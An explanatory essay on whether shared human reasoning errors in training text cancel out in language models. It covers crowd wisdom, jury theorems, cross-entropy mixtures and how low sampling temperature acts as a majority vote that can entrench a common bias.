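# Do human reasoning errors in training text average out in language models, or persist?

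## The hope that errors cancel, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting how existing text continues. The existing text, which researchers call the corpus, comes from millions of people who contradict one another and make reasoning errors. Psychologists have studied some of these errors for half a century because so many people make them in the same way. It is not obvious what happens to such errors in training.

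The gambler's fallacy is a convenient example. Someone who sees a roulette wheel land on red six times in a row may say that black is due, even though each spin is independent of the ones before. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman attributed this mistake to a broader habit of expecting even short runs of chance events to look random, which makes another red seem less fitting than a black.

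A large corpus will contain the gambler's fallacy in several forms. Gamblers on forums and in novels bet on black because they think it is due. Probability textbooks give the right answer, often without mentioning the wrong one. Encyclopedia articles describe the mistake and quote people making it, so "black is due" also appears in texts whose writers know it is wrong. Some people commit the fallacy without stating any belief, when they make up a "random" string of heads and tails and switch between the two too often. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) reports the same excess of switching in coin flips generated by some OpenAI models of the time, and suggests human-made sequences on the internet as one possible source of the models' ability to generate flips. A model trained on all of this text must still predict what comes after "six reds in a row, so the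 next spin will probably be".

### The argument

The hope is that the mistakes wash out. As an argument it has three premises:

1. Authors' errors differ. People go wrong in different ways and on different occasions.
2. Training combines the authors. The model learns from all of them and ends up with a blend of what they would write.
3. The model reports what the authors have in common. Asked a question, it gives the answer on which their texts converge and drops the oddities of any one of them.

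If all of this holds, a model could reason better than its typical author, and perhaps better than any of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) state this hope most explicitly in *Transcendence*. They trained models only on records of human chess games. Models that had seen only players rated up to 1,000 or 1,300 reached around 1,500 when set to choose their most probable move. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain, which they describe as "the removal of diverse human biases and errors", to an implicit majority vote among the players. This depends heavily on the errors being diverse. Their model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass its sources, and they suspect that the better players' moves were too similar.

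Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes the broader claim in Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton* that big networks "can do much better than their training data". Hinton recalls training a network to recognise handwritten digits after giving half the examples wrong labels and leaving them wrong throughout. The network still got its error rate down to 5% or less. The story is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens when the wrong labels agree with each other, for example when every mislabelled seven is marked as a one.

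In a Programmable Mutter post, *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell accepts the chess result provided that "mediocre players' errors aren't highly correlated". A reader commenting on the post asks what happens if the orthodoxy is itself wrong. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, expect the errors to survive. Because biased people write the training text and supply the instructions and ratings used later, they think human biases are likely to "creep into LLMs" (large language models). Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, starts from the puzzle of why models trained on contradictory answers tend to favour the correct one. Without an explanation, nobody can predict when this will stop working.

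There are three possible outcomes. The errors may cancel, as hoped. They may persist, as we would expect if the authors all make the same mistake. Or the model may learn which kinds of text contain the error and answer according to context, continuing a gambler's monologue with "black" and an exam question with the right probability. Averaging requires training to blend the authors, but in this third case the model has in effect kept them apart, so nothing has averaged out.

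A single correct answer doesn't show whether errors have cancelled out or still appear in other contexts. A model that gets the roulette question right in an exam format may have no tendency towards the gambler's fallacy, or it may only have learned to give textbook answers to exam questions. The outcome may also differ between errors. The gambler's fallacy has a name and a large literature warning against it. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people with statistical training avoid it but fall into similar fallacies when the problem is more intricate and less transparent. The training text presumably contains fewer corrections of those subtler mistakes, and some of the experts who might have written corrections make the same mistakes.

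### Random error, shared error and cognitive bias

Kahneman and two co-authors later wrote a book, *Noise*, about the difference the first premise depends on. An extract, Maria Shriver's *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describes teams at a shooting range. One team's shots scatter widely, while another's land systematically off target. Averaging the scattered shots gives a point near the bull's-eye if they scatter evenly around it, but the average of the off-target shots is as far off as the shots themselves.

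Scatter of this sort is random error, which varies between people or occasions with no common direction. A shared error is one that many authors, answers or models make in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure of human judgement from a stated standard, such as logic, probability theory or consistent choice. Cognitive biases are a steady source of shared errors, but people can also copy mistakes from each other. Krestnikov uses the term coherent error for a wrong answer that is produced by one consistent rule and is therefore predictable from the question. For example, a pupil who always adds fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms makes coherent errors, unlike one who guesses.

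People's errors can cluster on one wrong answer, as they did when Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 undergraduates about two hospitals. One hospital had about 45 births a day and the other about 15, and the students had to say which would record more days on which over 60% of the babies were boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples stray further from 50%. Only 21 students chose it, while 21 chose the larger hospital and 53 said the two would be about the same. A majority vote would have given the wrong answer, and there is no reason to think that a bigger class would have done better.

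Three biases come up often in work on language models. The first is anchoring, in which an initial number pulls a later estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 when it landed on 65. Taking the median reduces the effect of scatter between individuals, but the two medians still differed by 20 points. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

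Framing is a change in people's choices caused by describing the same facts in different words. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the example of a treatment that looks better with a "90% survival rate" than with the equivalent "10% mortality rate". Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument as valid because one believes its conclusion. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" is invalid, since the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers, but it sounds right because roses are flowers.

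### What counts as a departure

"Bias" can also mean social prejudice, which is a separate problem from reasoning errors. When a model treats two identical loan applications differently because of the applicants' race, that is primarily a failure of fairness. Malberg and colleagues distinguish the well-studied gender, ethical and political biases of models from cognitive biases, but the categories overlap, since their own list of 30 cognitive biases includes stereotyping and favouring one's own group.

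A factual error is a different kind of mistake. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may reason flawlessly from that belief, and an atlas is enough to show that it's wrong. A biased judgement, however, can be correct by luck. If the wheel pushes someone's estimate upwards and the true figure happens to be high, the answer is right, but anchoring still influenced it. The evidence for a bias therefore lies more in how answers shift across questions than in whether any one of them is correct.

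Calling such a shift an error also requires a standard for what the answers should have been. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses the two standards usual in economics. The one for beliefs is Bayes' law, the rule for revising a belief given new information. Tversky and Kahneman tested people against it by describing a man supposedly drawn from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The description was worthless as evidence about his job, so the chance that he was an engineer should have stayed at 70%. People put it at 50%, and gave the same answer when the group held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

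The standard for preferences is expected utility, a theory of consistent choice under risk. Bini and colleagues illustrate it with a pair of questions that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In one, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a coin-flip chance of winning another $1,000 and a certain $500. Most people take the certain $500. In the other, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a coin-flip chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. Most people take the gamble. Yet both questions offer the same final sums, $1,500 for sure or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Either choice is consistent with expected utility on its own, but making both violates it if one accepts that final sums are what should matter.

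The choice of standard also affects what we can hope a model will learn from a corpus. Bini and colleagues conjecture that more training data helps large models find "statistical ground truths", which would improve answers about beliefs. The text may contain no such truth about preferences. If most people gamble to avoid a loss, a model that learns to do the same accurately reflects their behavior.

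### How a model learns and how it answers

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece more probable. Nothing in this procedure marks a text as sound or flawed. In the simplified setting that Zhang and colleagues study, the ideal result is the average of the writers' own probabilities. Hinton argues that a model has to understand a question to predict the first word of its answer, so next-word prediction is less shallow than it sounds.

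Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller, chosen dataset or on feedback to shape how it answers. People often write the example answers and rate the model's attempts, so human judgement influences the model a second time, this time from a much smaller group. Developers also use verifiable rewards, which are training signals from an automatic check of the answer, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

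Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answer. Suppose a model gives the correct reply about roulette a probability of 60% and the fallacious one 40%. At a temperature of 1, it errs 40% of the time. Near zero, it almost always gives the correct reply, but if the percentages were reversed, it would almost always commit the fallacy. A low temperature can therefore turn a blend of authors into something like a majority vote, which is why the third premise is stated separately from the second.

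### The bias score

To measure a bias in a model, researchers ask it a control question and a treatment version that differs only by adding a feature that should not affect the answer. The bias score is the difference between the answers.

In Malberg and colleagues' test for anchoring, the model plays a manager who has to decide, for instance, what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. The control asks for an allocation between 0% and 100%. The treatment first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. In its simplest form the score is

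k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers and k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction of the human bias. If a model answered 40% in the control and 60% in the treatment, the shift would be 20 points, and dividing by the larger answer gives a score of 0.33. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no shift.

In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman remarks that people can recognise bias in one decision, while noise is statistical and can't be seen in a single judgement. In models, even bias takes many questions to detect, because a single pair of answers proves little. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that picked its answers at random. It had no bias, so its scores averaged about zero for the biases tested, but their average size, ignoring the sign, was 0.54, larger than for any of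 the 20 real models. The models' smaller shifts mostly went in the human direction, and the team found each of the 30 biases in at least some models. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, likewise gathered more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models to study eight biases.

The score is also only as reliable as the claim that the added feature should not matter. That claim is easier to defend for a wheel of fortune, which is visibly random, than for a question that mentions 87% of a budget, since a sensible manager might take the number as a hint about what is normal. The budget question also has no correct allocation against which to judge whether the shift did any harm. *CogBias* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by using only tasks with a computable correct answer, so that a shift can be checked against the truth as well as against the control.

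Both versions of a question are usually written in the same style, often that of a multiple-choice test. A score near zero in that style is equally consistent with a model whose errors have cancelled and a model that makes them only in other kinds of text. To distinguish the two, researchers need to ask the same pair of questions once in the voice of a statistics tutor and once in the voice of a gambler at a roulette table.

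## When averaging removes error and when it does not

The best-known evidence for the first premise, that people's errors differ enough to cancel, comes from a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Some were butchers and farmers, while others had little basis for their guesses. *Vox Populi* (1907), by the statistician Francis Galton, reports that the median of the 787 usable guesses was 1,207 lb and that the ox weighed 1,198 lb.

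The crowd did even better than Galton realised. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the original worksheets and found copying mistakes in the published figures. In the corrected figures, the ox weighed 1,197 lb, the mean guess was also 1,197 lb, and the median was 1,208 lb. Individual guesses were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of about 62 lb. If those errors were independent and had no common direction, the mean of 787 guesses would typically miss by about 2 lb (62 divided by the square root of 787). The exact match was therefore partly luck, but any error the visitors shared was probably no more than a few pounds.

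In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) cites recent analyses of professional forecasts in which the mean or median was often only modestly better than a forecaster picked at random. Striking successes may have made the wisdom of crowds seem more reliable than it is.

### Scatter shrinks, shared error stays

A short calculation shows what made the difference at Plymouth. Suppose N people judge the same quantity. Each judgement equals the truth, plus an error b that everyone shares, plus an individual error that averages zero across people and has variance s². Every judgement contains b in full, so their average does too. The individual errors partly cancel, and if they are independent, the variance of their average is s²/N. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

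mean squared error = b² + s²/N

With a shared error of 20 and an individual spread of 50, the formula gives:

| Number of judgements | Shared part (b²) | Scatter (s²/N) | Typical error (square root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 2,500 | 53.9 |
| 100 | 400 | 25 | 20.6 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 0.25 | 20.0 |

Averaging the estimates of the first hundred people removes most of the error, and adding another 9,900 people removes almost no more. The larger crowd also makes the remaining error harder to notice. Judging by the scatter alone, a reader would expect the average of all 10,000 estimates to be within about half a unit of the truth, but it is 20 units away.

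If training averaged the millions of authors in a corpus, the result would fall near the bottom of this table, where the scatter is gone but the shared error remains. Contradictions among authors show only that s is large. A crowd with no shared error can disagree exactly as much as a crowd with a shared error of 20, and nobody can tell the two apart without knowing the right answer.

### The same problem with votes

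For a question with two possible answers, a majority vote is the counterpart of averaging. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) assumes that voters are independent and that each is right with the same probability, above one half. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right then rises towards certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With enough tosses, the more likely side almost always comes up more often.

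If 101 voters are each independently right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the figure is above 99.9%. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, however, the majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 almost never is. With enough voters, a slight individual tendency towards the wrong answer makes a majority mistake nearly certain. In Tversky and Kahneman's hospital problem, a bigger class answering in the same proportions would have made the wrong majority answer more certain.

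Votes can also be correlated when a secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, because the votes can still have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples include shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and a hot room that makes everyone concentrate badly. If a dishonest witness fools one juror, the witness has probably fooled the others too.

Later versions of the theorem allow for this by letting the voters' competence depend on the circumstances. Suppose the evidence points the right way on 80% of questions, and each person gets those right 60% of the time. On the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each person is right only 40% of the time. A single person then gets 56% of the questions right. A very large crowd gets nearly all of the straightforward questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, for a total of about 80%. In the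 words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the group cannot beat the facts", which here means that adding more people cannot raise the total above 80%.

In this example, the crowd does much better than a single member overall but worse on the misleading questions. Psychologists who study cognitive biases choose questions on which intuition misleads people, so their questions tend to fall into the misleading 20%. A crowd can therefore score well on average even when voting has made shared errors worse.

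### How many independent judges a crowd is worth

Another way to describe correlated errors is as a discount on the size of the crowd. A set of dependent sources carries only as much information as some smaller number of independent ones, as Clemen and Winkler showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Suppose that the errors of any two judges have the same correlation ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always rise and fall together. Correlation then multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, compared with independent judges. The effective number of judges is therefore

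N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) credits this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce the effective number of judges. If ρ is 0.1, a hundred judges are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and ten thousand are equivalent to just under ten. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are.

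This formula and the error decomposition can describe the same situation. If the judges in the table share an error of 20 points that is upward on some questions and downward on others, the correlation between two judges' errors is 20²/(20² + 50²), or about 0.14, and the ceiling is about seven. Ten thousand of these judges do about as well as seven judges whose individual errors are just as large but independent.

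However, a correlation measures how errors vary around their own average, so a constant shared error, such as an overestimate of 20, does not affect it. A crowd can therefore have a high effective number and still be badly biased.

Kohli estimated the effective number for people who judged whether one sentence follows from another. Ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, while nine language models doing similar tasks were equivalent to little more than two. The human figures may be too high, because Kohli counted the majority verdict of 100 annotators as the correct answer. If most annotators misread a sentence in the same way, this method counts their shared mistake as correct and the few proper readings as errors.

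The diversity prediction theorem states that the squared error of a crowd's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. People sometimes cite it to show that disagreement is useful. Douven, following earlier critics, points out that the theorem is only an algebraic identity and that its terms cannot change independently. When people guess more wildly, the variance increases, but so does the average individual error, so more disagreement does not necessarily make the average more accurate. In one set of forecasting data, wider disagreement went with a larger collective error.

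Better evidence supports the value of weakly correlated errors. Douven describes recent work in which human groups with less correlated probability judgements were more accurate, even after the researchers accounted for members' individual accuracy. Errors in training text need this sort of diversity to average out, and the number of opinions in the text does not provide it.

### Biases that survive in human crowds

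Betting is a demanding test because people get regular feedback and lose money when they are wrong. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) ran a season-long experiment in which American football fans wagered more than $20,000. The fans bet against a point spread, a handicap on the favourite, so a bet on that team paid only if the team won by more than the spread.

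The spreads in the experiment put the favourites at a disadvantage. Fans still chose favourites more often than underdogs, even when they knew this. The bias grew over the season, even as fans gained experience. The researchers link this growth to how fans explained their wins and losses, which reinforced their reliance on intuition.

The bias disappeared when the crowd estimated the difference in points between the teams. A fan choosing a side may ask only which team is better and forget the handicap, whereas estimating a margin requires thinking about how much better it is. Whether a crowd's errors cancel can therefore depend on the form of the question, not just on the people and the subject matter.

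Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found that voting worsened a shared tendency to underprice expensive art. They asked 20 art professionals and 20 graduate students to estimate the market prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. The average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the professionals' majority vote was right only 10% of the time.

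The professionals may not have been reasoning badly. Expensive artworks are rare, so it makes sense for someone looking at an unfamiliar piece to lean towards a low price. But everyone on the panel knows this, and a vote counts that knowledge once for every member, so the evidence that a particular work is valuable has to outweigh all of these repetitions. Something similar could happen in a corpus where thousands of authors repeat one rule of thumb, even if each has a good reason to use it.

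### Recovering a correct minority answer

Prelec and colleagues propose a way to do better than the majority. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. They then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted.

One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered, presumably because they could see why others would think of Philadelphia. On average, people predicted more yes votes than there were, so the correct answer, "no," was surprisingly popular. When the question was whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, the correct answer, "yes," won the majority and also got more votes than people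 had predicted, so the rule kept the majority's answer.

To see why this works, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60% say yes given that it is not. People know roughly how popular the answer would be in either case, but not which case is real, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, below the average prediction, which indicates that "yes" is wrong even though most people chose it.

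Prelec and colleagues prove that giving more weight to confident people cannot work in general, even with unlimited numbers of perfectly rational respondents. They construct idealised versions of the Philadelphia and Columbia questions. In both, two-thirds of people say yes, the yes voters are 67% confident and the no voters 83% confident, but the correct answers are opposite. Only people's predictions of how others will vote distinguish the questions. The figures in the example imply an average predicted yes vote of about 81% for Philadelphia and 42% for Columbia, against an actual 67% for both.

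This result is relevant to training on text because how often writers assert something, and how sure they sound, is the kind of information the proof shows to be insufficient. A corpus also contains sentences like "most people think it's Philadelphia", which are closer to the predictions the rule requires. Those sentences could help a model find the right answer, but only if it treats them differently from ordinary assertions.

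Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for the state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a fairly even split, so the rule could rarely overturn a majority. For the artworks, the rule reduced the share of votes needed for a high price from half to about a quarter, and the bias towards low prices disappeared.

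The rule grew out of Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum, a scheme meant to make people answer honestly when nobody can check their answers. It rewards respondents for predicting others' answers accurately and for giving answers that are more common than predicted. Under the theory's assumptions, people expect to earn most by telling the truth. The scheme also discourages respondents from lowering their predictions to help a favoured answer win.

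Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can fail when people's evidence is incomplete or misleading, because the answer that best fits that evidence may be wrong. The theory also assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' law, although it tolerates some departures, such as people predicting only the vote they would expect if their own answer were right.

These conditions make the rule less promising for cognitive biases than for gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing about Harrisburg. The rule needs a minority who have the right answer, and preferably who can see why others will miss it. The 21 students who chose the smaller hospital might have formed such a minority, but Tversky and Kahneman did not ask them to predict the other answers. Anchoring looks harder to correct, because if an initial number pulls nearly everyone's estimate and few people notice, it will probably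 also pull their predictions of others' estimates.

### Attempts with classifiers and language models

Luo and Liu (2019), in *Machine Truth Serum*, adapted the rule to classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories such as spam and legitimate email. They trained 15 classifiers on each of 12 datasets. Classifiers don't predict each other's answers, so they trained an additional model for each one to predict how many of the others would agree with it. They then compared these predictions with the actual votes and chose the surprisingly popular category.

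They also tried a more direct method, training a single model to recognise items on which the majority is wrong. On items where the vote was close, its gain over majority voting ranged from one additional correct answer in 81 items of satellite data to 70 in 76 items of email. The gains from the version with predicted votes varied less, from about 4% to 32% of the close items. On the three datasets where Luo and Liu compared overall accuracy, the better of their two methods beat a weighted vote by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points.

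Unlike the original rule, the direct method needs many examples whose right answers are already known, so that the model can learn when the majority is wrong. Such examples are easy to find for spam, but if few people have noticed a shared error, the available labels may contain it too.

A language model is even less like a panel of voters, since it gives one set of probabilities and has no separate members to poll. To work around this, *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) divides each answer's probability given the question by its probability after only a question mark, and chooses the answer with the highest ratio. For example, a model asked which Dutch city is home to the government may favour Amsterdam because it is mentioned so often. Dividing by each answer's general probability gives The Hague a better chance.

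Goel tested the method on the base models GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to attract false answers, many of them popular misconceptions. With the smallest LLaMA-2 model, choosing the most probable answer gave 34% accuracy and choosing the highest ratio gave 58%. But much of this gain may come from answer length rather than popularity. Long answers have low probabilities because they contain more words, and correcting for length alone raised accuracy to 54%. Length does not explain every gain, however. In the largest GPT-2 model, correcting for length made no difference, while the ratio raised accuracy from 36% to 52%.

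The results also varied sharply by type of question. For the smallest LLaMA-2 model, accuracy on common misconceptions rose from 33% to 73%. On logical falsehoods, which include questions like "Are all real numbers real numbers?", it fell from 86% to 29%. On misinformation it fell from 75% to 8%, and Goel notes that the benchmark's correct answer there is often "I have no comment". A method that favours unexpected answers does well on questions chosen because the expected answer tends to be wrong. On two tests of common sense whose questions were not chosen this way, the ratio mostly matched or improved on the usual method, though some of the gains were small.

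Goel's ratio leaves out the information that made the human version work. The probability of "Amsterdam" after a bare question mark reflects how common the word is in text. It is not a prediction of how many people would give that answer to this question, and no informed minority helps produce it. The ratio can therefore boost an unusual falsehood just as much as an unusual truth.

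## What next-word training does with texts that disagree

Galton collected the guesses and took their median. Nobody does this for a training corpus, so if authors' errors cancel, it must happen during training or when the model produces its answers. The two remaining premises of the hopeful argument are that training combines what different authors wrote and that the model's answers give what those texts have in common.

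### Training copies the mix of answers

During pretraining, the loss on each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it in advance. The loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Researchers call the average loss cross-entropy, and training adjusts the model to lower it.

Suppose that 60% of the texts about six reds in a row at roulette continue with the right answer and 40% continue with "black". A model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67. The loss is 0.69 at 50% and 0.98 at 90%. The loss is lowest when the model's probability matches the share of texts with the right answer, so training would lower the 90% model's probability toward 60%.

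The same holds for any number of answers. If f(y|x) is the share of texts that answer question x with y, and q(y|x) is the model's probability for that answer, then

cross-entropy = −Σ f(y|x) log q(y|x) = H(f) + D(f‖q)

The first term, H(f), depends only on how much the texts disagree, so no model can reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the model and the texts. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals f. An ideal model, with unlimited data and the flexibility to learn any pattern, therefore ends up with q = f. If each of k authors is equally likely to have written the answer, and author i gives answer y with probability f_i(y|x), this means

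f(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

Next-word training teaches a model the mixture of answers in its training texts, which is different from their average. If half the texts put the African share of United Nations members at 25% and the other half at 45%, the average is 35%, a figure nobody wrote. A model that has learned the mixture answers 25% half the time and 45% half the time.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists five ways an imitator could outperform people. The first is that a model can consistently give the average answer, whose error is smaller than the average person's. This is correct for the model in the essay, which fits numerical answers and predicts their mean. Next-word training does not push a model toward the mean in this way.

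Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) test the mixture result fairly directly in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave half of them a second biography that contradicted the first on one point, such as which university the person attended. They then trained four existing language models further on these texts. The models gave the two conflicting answers nearly equal probabilities, for example 0.43 and 0.41 in one model and 0.34 and 0.35 in another. Without a conflict, the answer had a probability between 0.60 and 0.66.

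A model processes text in a series of layers, and the conflict became visible only in the last few. Before those, models trained on contradictory biographies were about as confident as models trained on consistent ones. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits may store the two facts. The models could have settled on one of the two universities, but on average they did not. The experiment could not have produced a compromise answer, because there is no halfway point between two universities.

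The second premise is therefore true only in a weak sense. Training combines the writers' answers, but it keeps every answer in proportion to its frequency. The proportions also depend on x, which includes all the preceding text, so a model can distinguish between different kinds of writer. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found that a chess model set to imitate weak players still encodes the concepts behind the better moves.

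### Why plain sampling cannot beat the best author

At a temperature of 1, the model draws its answers from the mixture with their learned probabilities. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model used in this way cannot outperform its best author. They give each answer a reward, which could be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so that an author's average reward is simply their accuracy. The proof then takes three steps:

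1. The expected reward of a randomly drawn answer is the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability.
2. The model's probabilities are the average of the authors' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of the authors' expected rewards.
3. An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it.

In symbols, where R stands for the average reward,

R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

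If three authors are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. It could match the best author only if all three were equally good.

This proof holds whether or not the authors share errors. Even independent errors do not cancel, because drawing from the mixture amounts to picking an author at random and repeating what that author would write. In the earlier table of judges, averaging 10,000 estimates cut the typical error from 53.9 to 20.0, but a single draw from the mixture of those estimates still has a typical error of 53.9.

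The proof assumes that every author is equally likely to answer every question. Zhang and colleagues note that a model might beat its best author without this assumption, and later work has examined that possibility.

### Temperature as a vote

Lowering the temperature changes the result because it exaggerates differences between probabilities. In the standard formula, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, also use, each probability is raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

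p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

If one answer has a probability of 60% and another 40% at a sampling temperature of τ = 1, the first is 1.5 times as likely as the second. At τ = 0.5 it is 1.5² = 2.25 times as likely, and at τ = 0.1 about 58 times. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100%.

Since the learned probabilities are the authors' averaged probabilities, the most probable answer is the one with the most support among them. This is why Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote. They prove that the model beats its best author at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, always giving the most probable answer would beat that author. The reason is that the model's average reward moves towards the reward of the most probable answer as the temperature falls. If that limit lies above the best author's reward, the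 model must pass the author at some temperature on the way. (Their proof uses a slightly different temperature formula, but the two formulas agree in the limit.)

The theorem leaves open whether the vote will be right. That depends on the authors' errors, as it does for a human jury.

"Majority" is also a loose description, because the winning answer needs only more support than any other single answer. It need not be anyone's most likely answer. Suppose two chess players in the same position each make the best move 40% of the time and a particular blunder 60% of the time, but their blunders differ. Each player's most likely move is a blunder, but in an equal mixture of the two, the best move has 40% and each blunder has 30%. Near a temperature of zero, a model trained on these two players would always choose the best move.

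Errors can average out even when all the training text comes from one person. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who sometimes picks an answer at random and otherwise gives the correct one. If there are 20 possible answers and the expert guesses 90% of the time, the correct answer comes up 14.5% of the time and each wrong answer 4.5% of the time. A model trained on this expert's answers and sampled at a temperature near zero would be right every time. The improvement is this large only because the expert's mistakes are spread evenly over the 19 wrong answers. A person with a cognitive bias makes the same mistake repeatedly, and a low temperature would make the model repeat it more consistently than the person does.

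### A hundred texts, two patterns of error

Suppose that 100 texts answer the same question and 40 of them are correct. In case A, the 60 wrong texts are spread evenly over 12 different wrong answers, with five texts each. In case B, 45 of the wrong texts share one answer, and the other 15 each give an answer of their own. Applying the temperature formula to the resulting mixtures gives these probabilities:

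| Temperature | Case A: correct | Case B: correct | Case B: shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 44% | 56% |
| 0.25 | more than 99% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 24% | 76% |
| near 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The writers are equally accurate in both cases, and most of them are wrong. At a temperature of 1, a test that recorded only how often the model was right would give the same result for both. A low temperature removes every error in case A, because the correct answer appears in 40 texts and each wrong answer in only five. In case B it removes the correct answer, because a wrong answer is more common. More text in the same proportions would not change the table.

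In Case B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the correct answer slightly, from 40% to 44%, because the scattered errors become less likely first. Below 0.5, the shared error dominates. A researcher who tested only temperatures of 1 and 0.5 might wrongly conclude that lowering the temperature reduces error in general.

Case A can also mislead. Krestnikov points out that if half the texts are correct and the errors take N equally common forms, a model that only copies frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each false one 0.5/N. It therefore rates the correct answer as more likely than any single false one, even though it has no preference for the truth.

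Questions that reveal a cognitive bias tend to resemble case B. In Tversky and Kahneman's hospital question, for example, most students gave the same wrong answer. A model that had learned exactly their mix of answers would be right 22% of the time at a temperature of 1, 12% of the time at 0.5, and never at a temperature near zero. A real corpus also includes textbooks that explain the hospital question, so a real model may do much better. The calculation shows only that if a bias dominates the texts, lowering the temperature makes the model give the biased answer more often.

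### Voting on words and voting on answers

The table treats each answer as a single unit, but language models write one piece of text at a time and apply the temperature at every step, so the vote is on the next word. Karan and Du prove that this differs from raising the probabilities of whole answers to the power 1/τ.

Their example translates into 18 texts about a probability. Eight texts answer "half", five answer "one third" and five answer "one quarter". "Half" is the most common answer, but ten answers begin with "one". Near a temperature of zero, the model starts with "one" and then adds "third" or "quarter", although each of those answers appears in only five texts. At a temperature of 0.5, "half" gets 39% if the formula applies word by word, but 56% if it applies to complete answers. Ordinary low-temperature sampling can therefore produce errors more often than a correct answer that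 is more common than any single error, just because two unrelated errors start with the same word.

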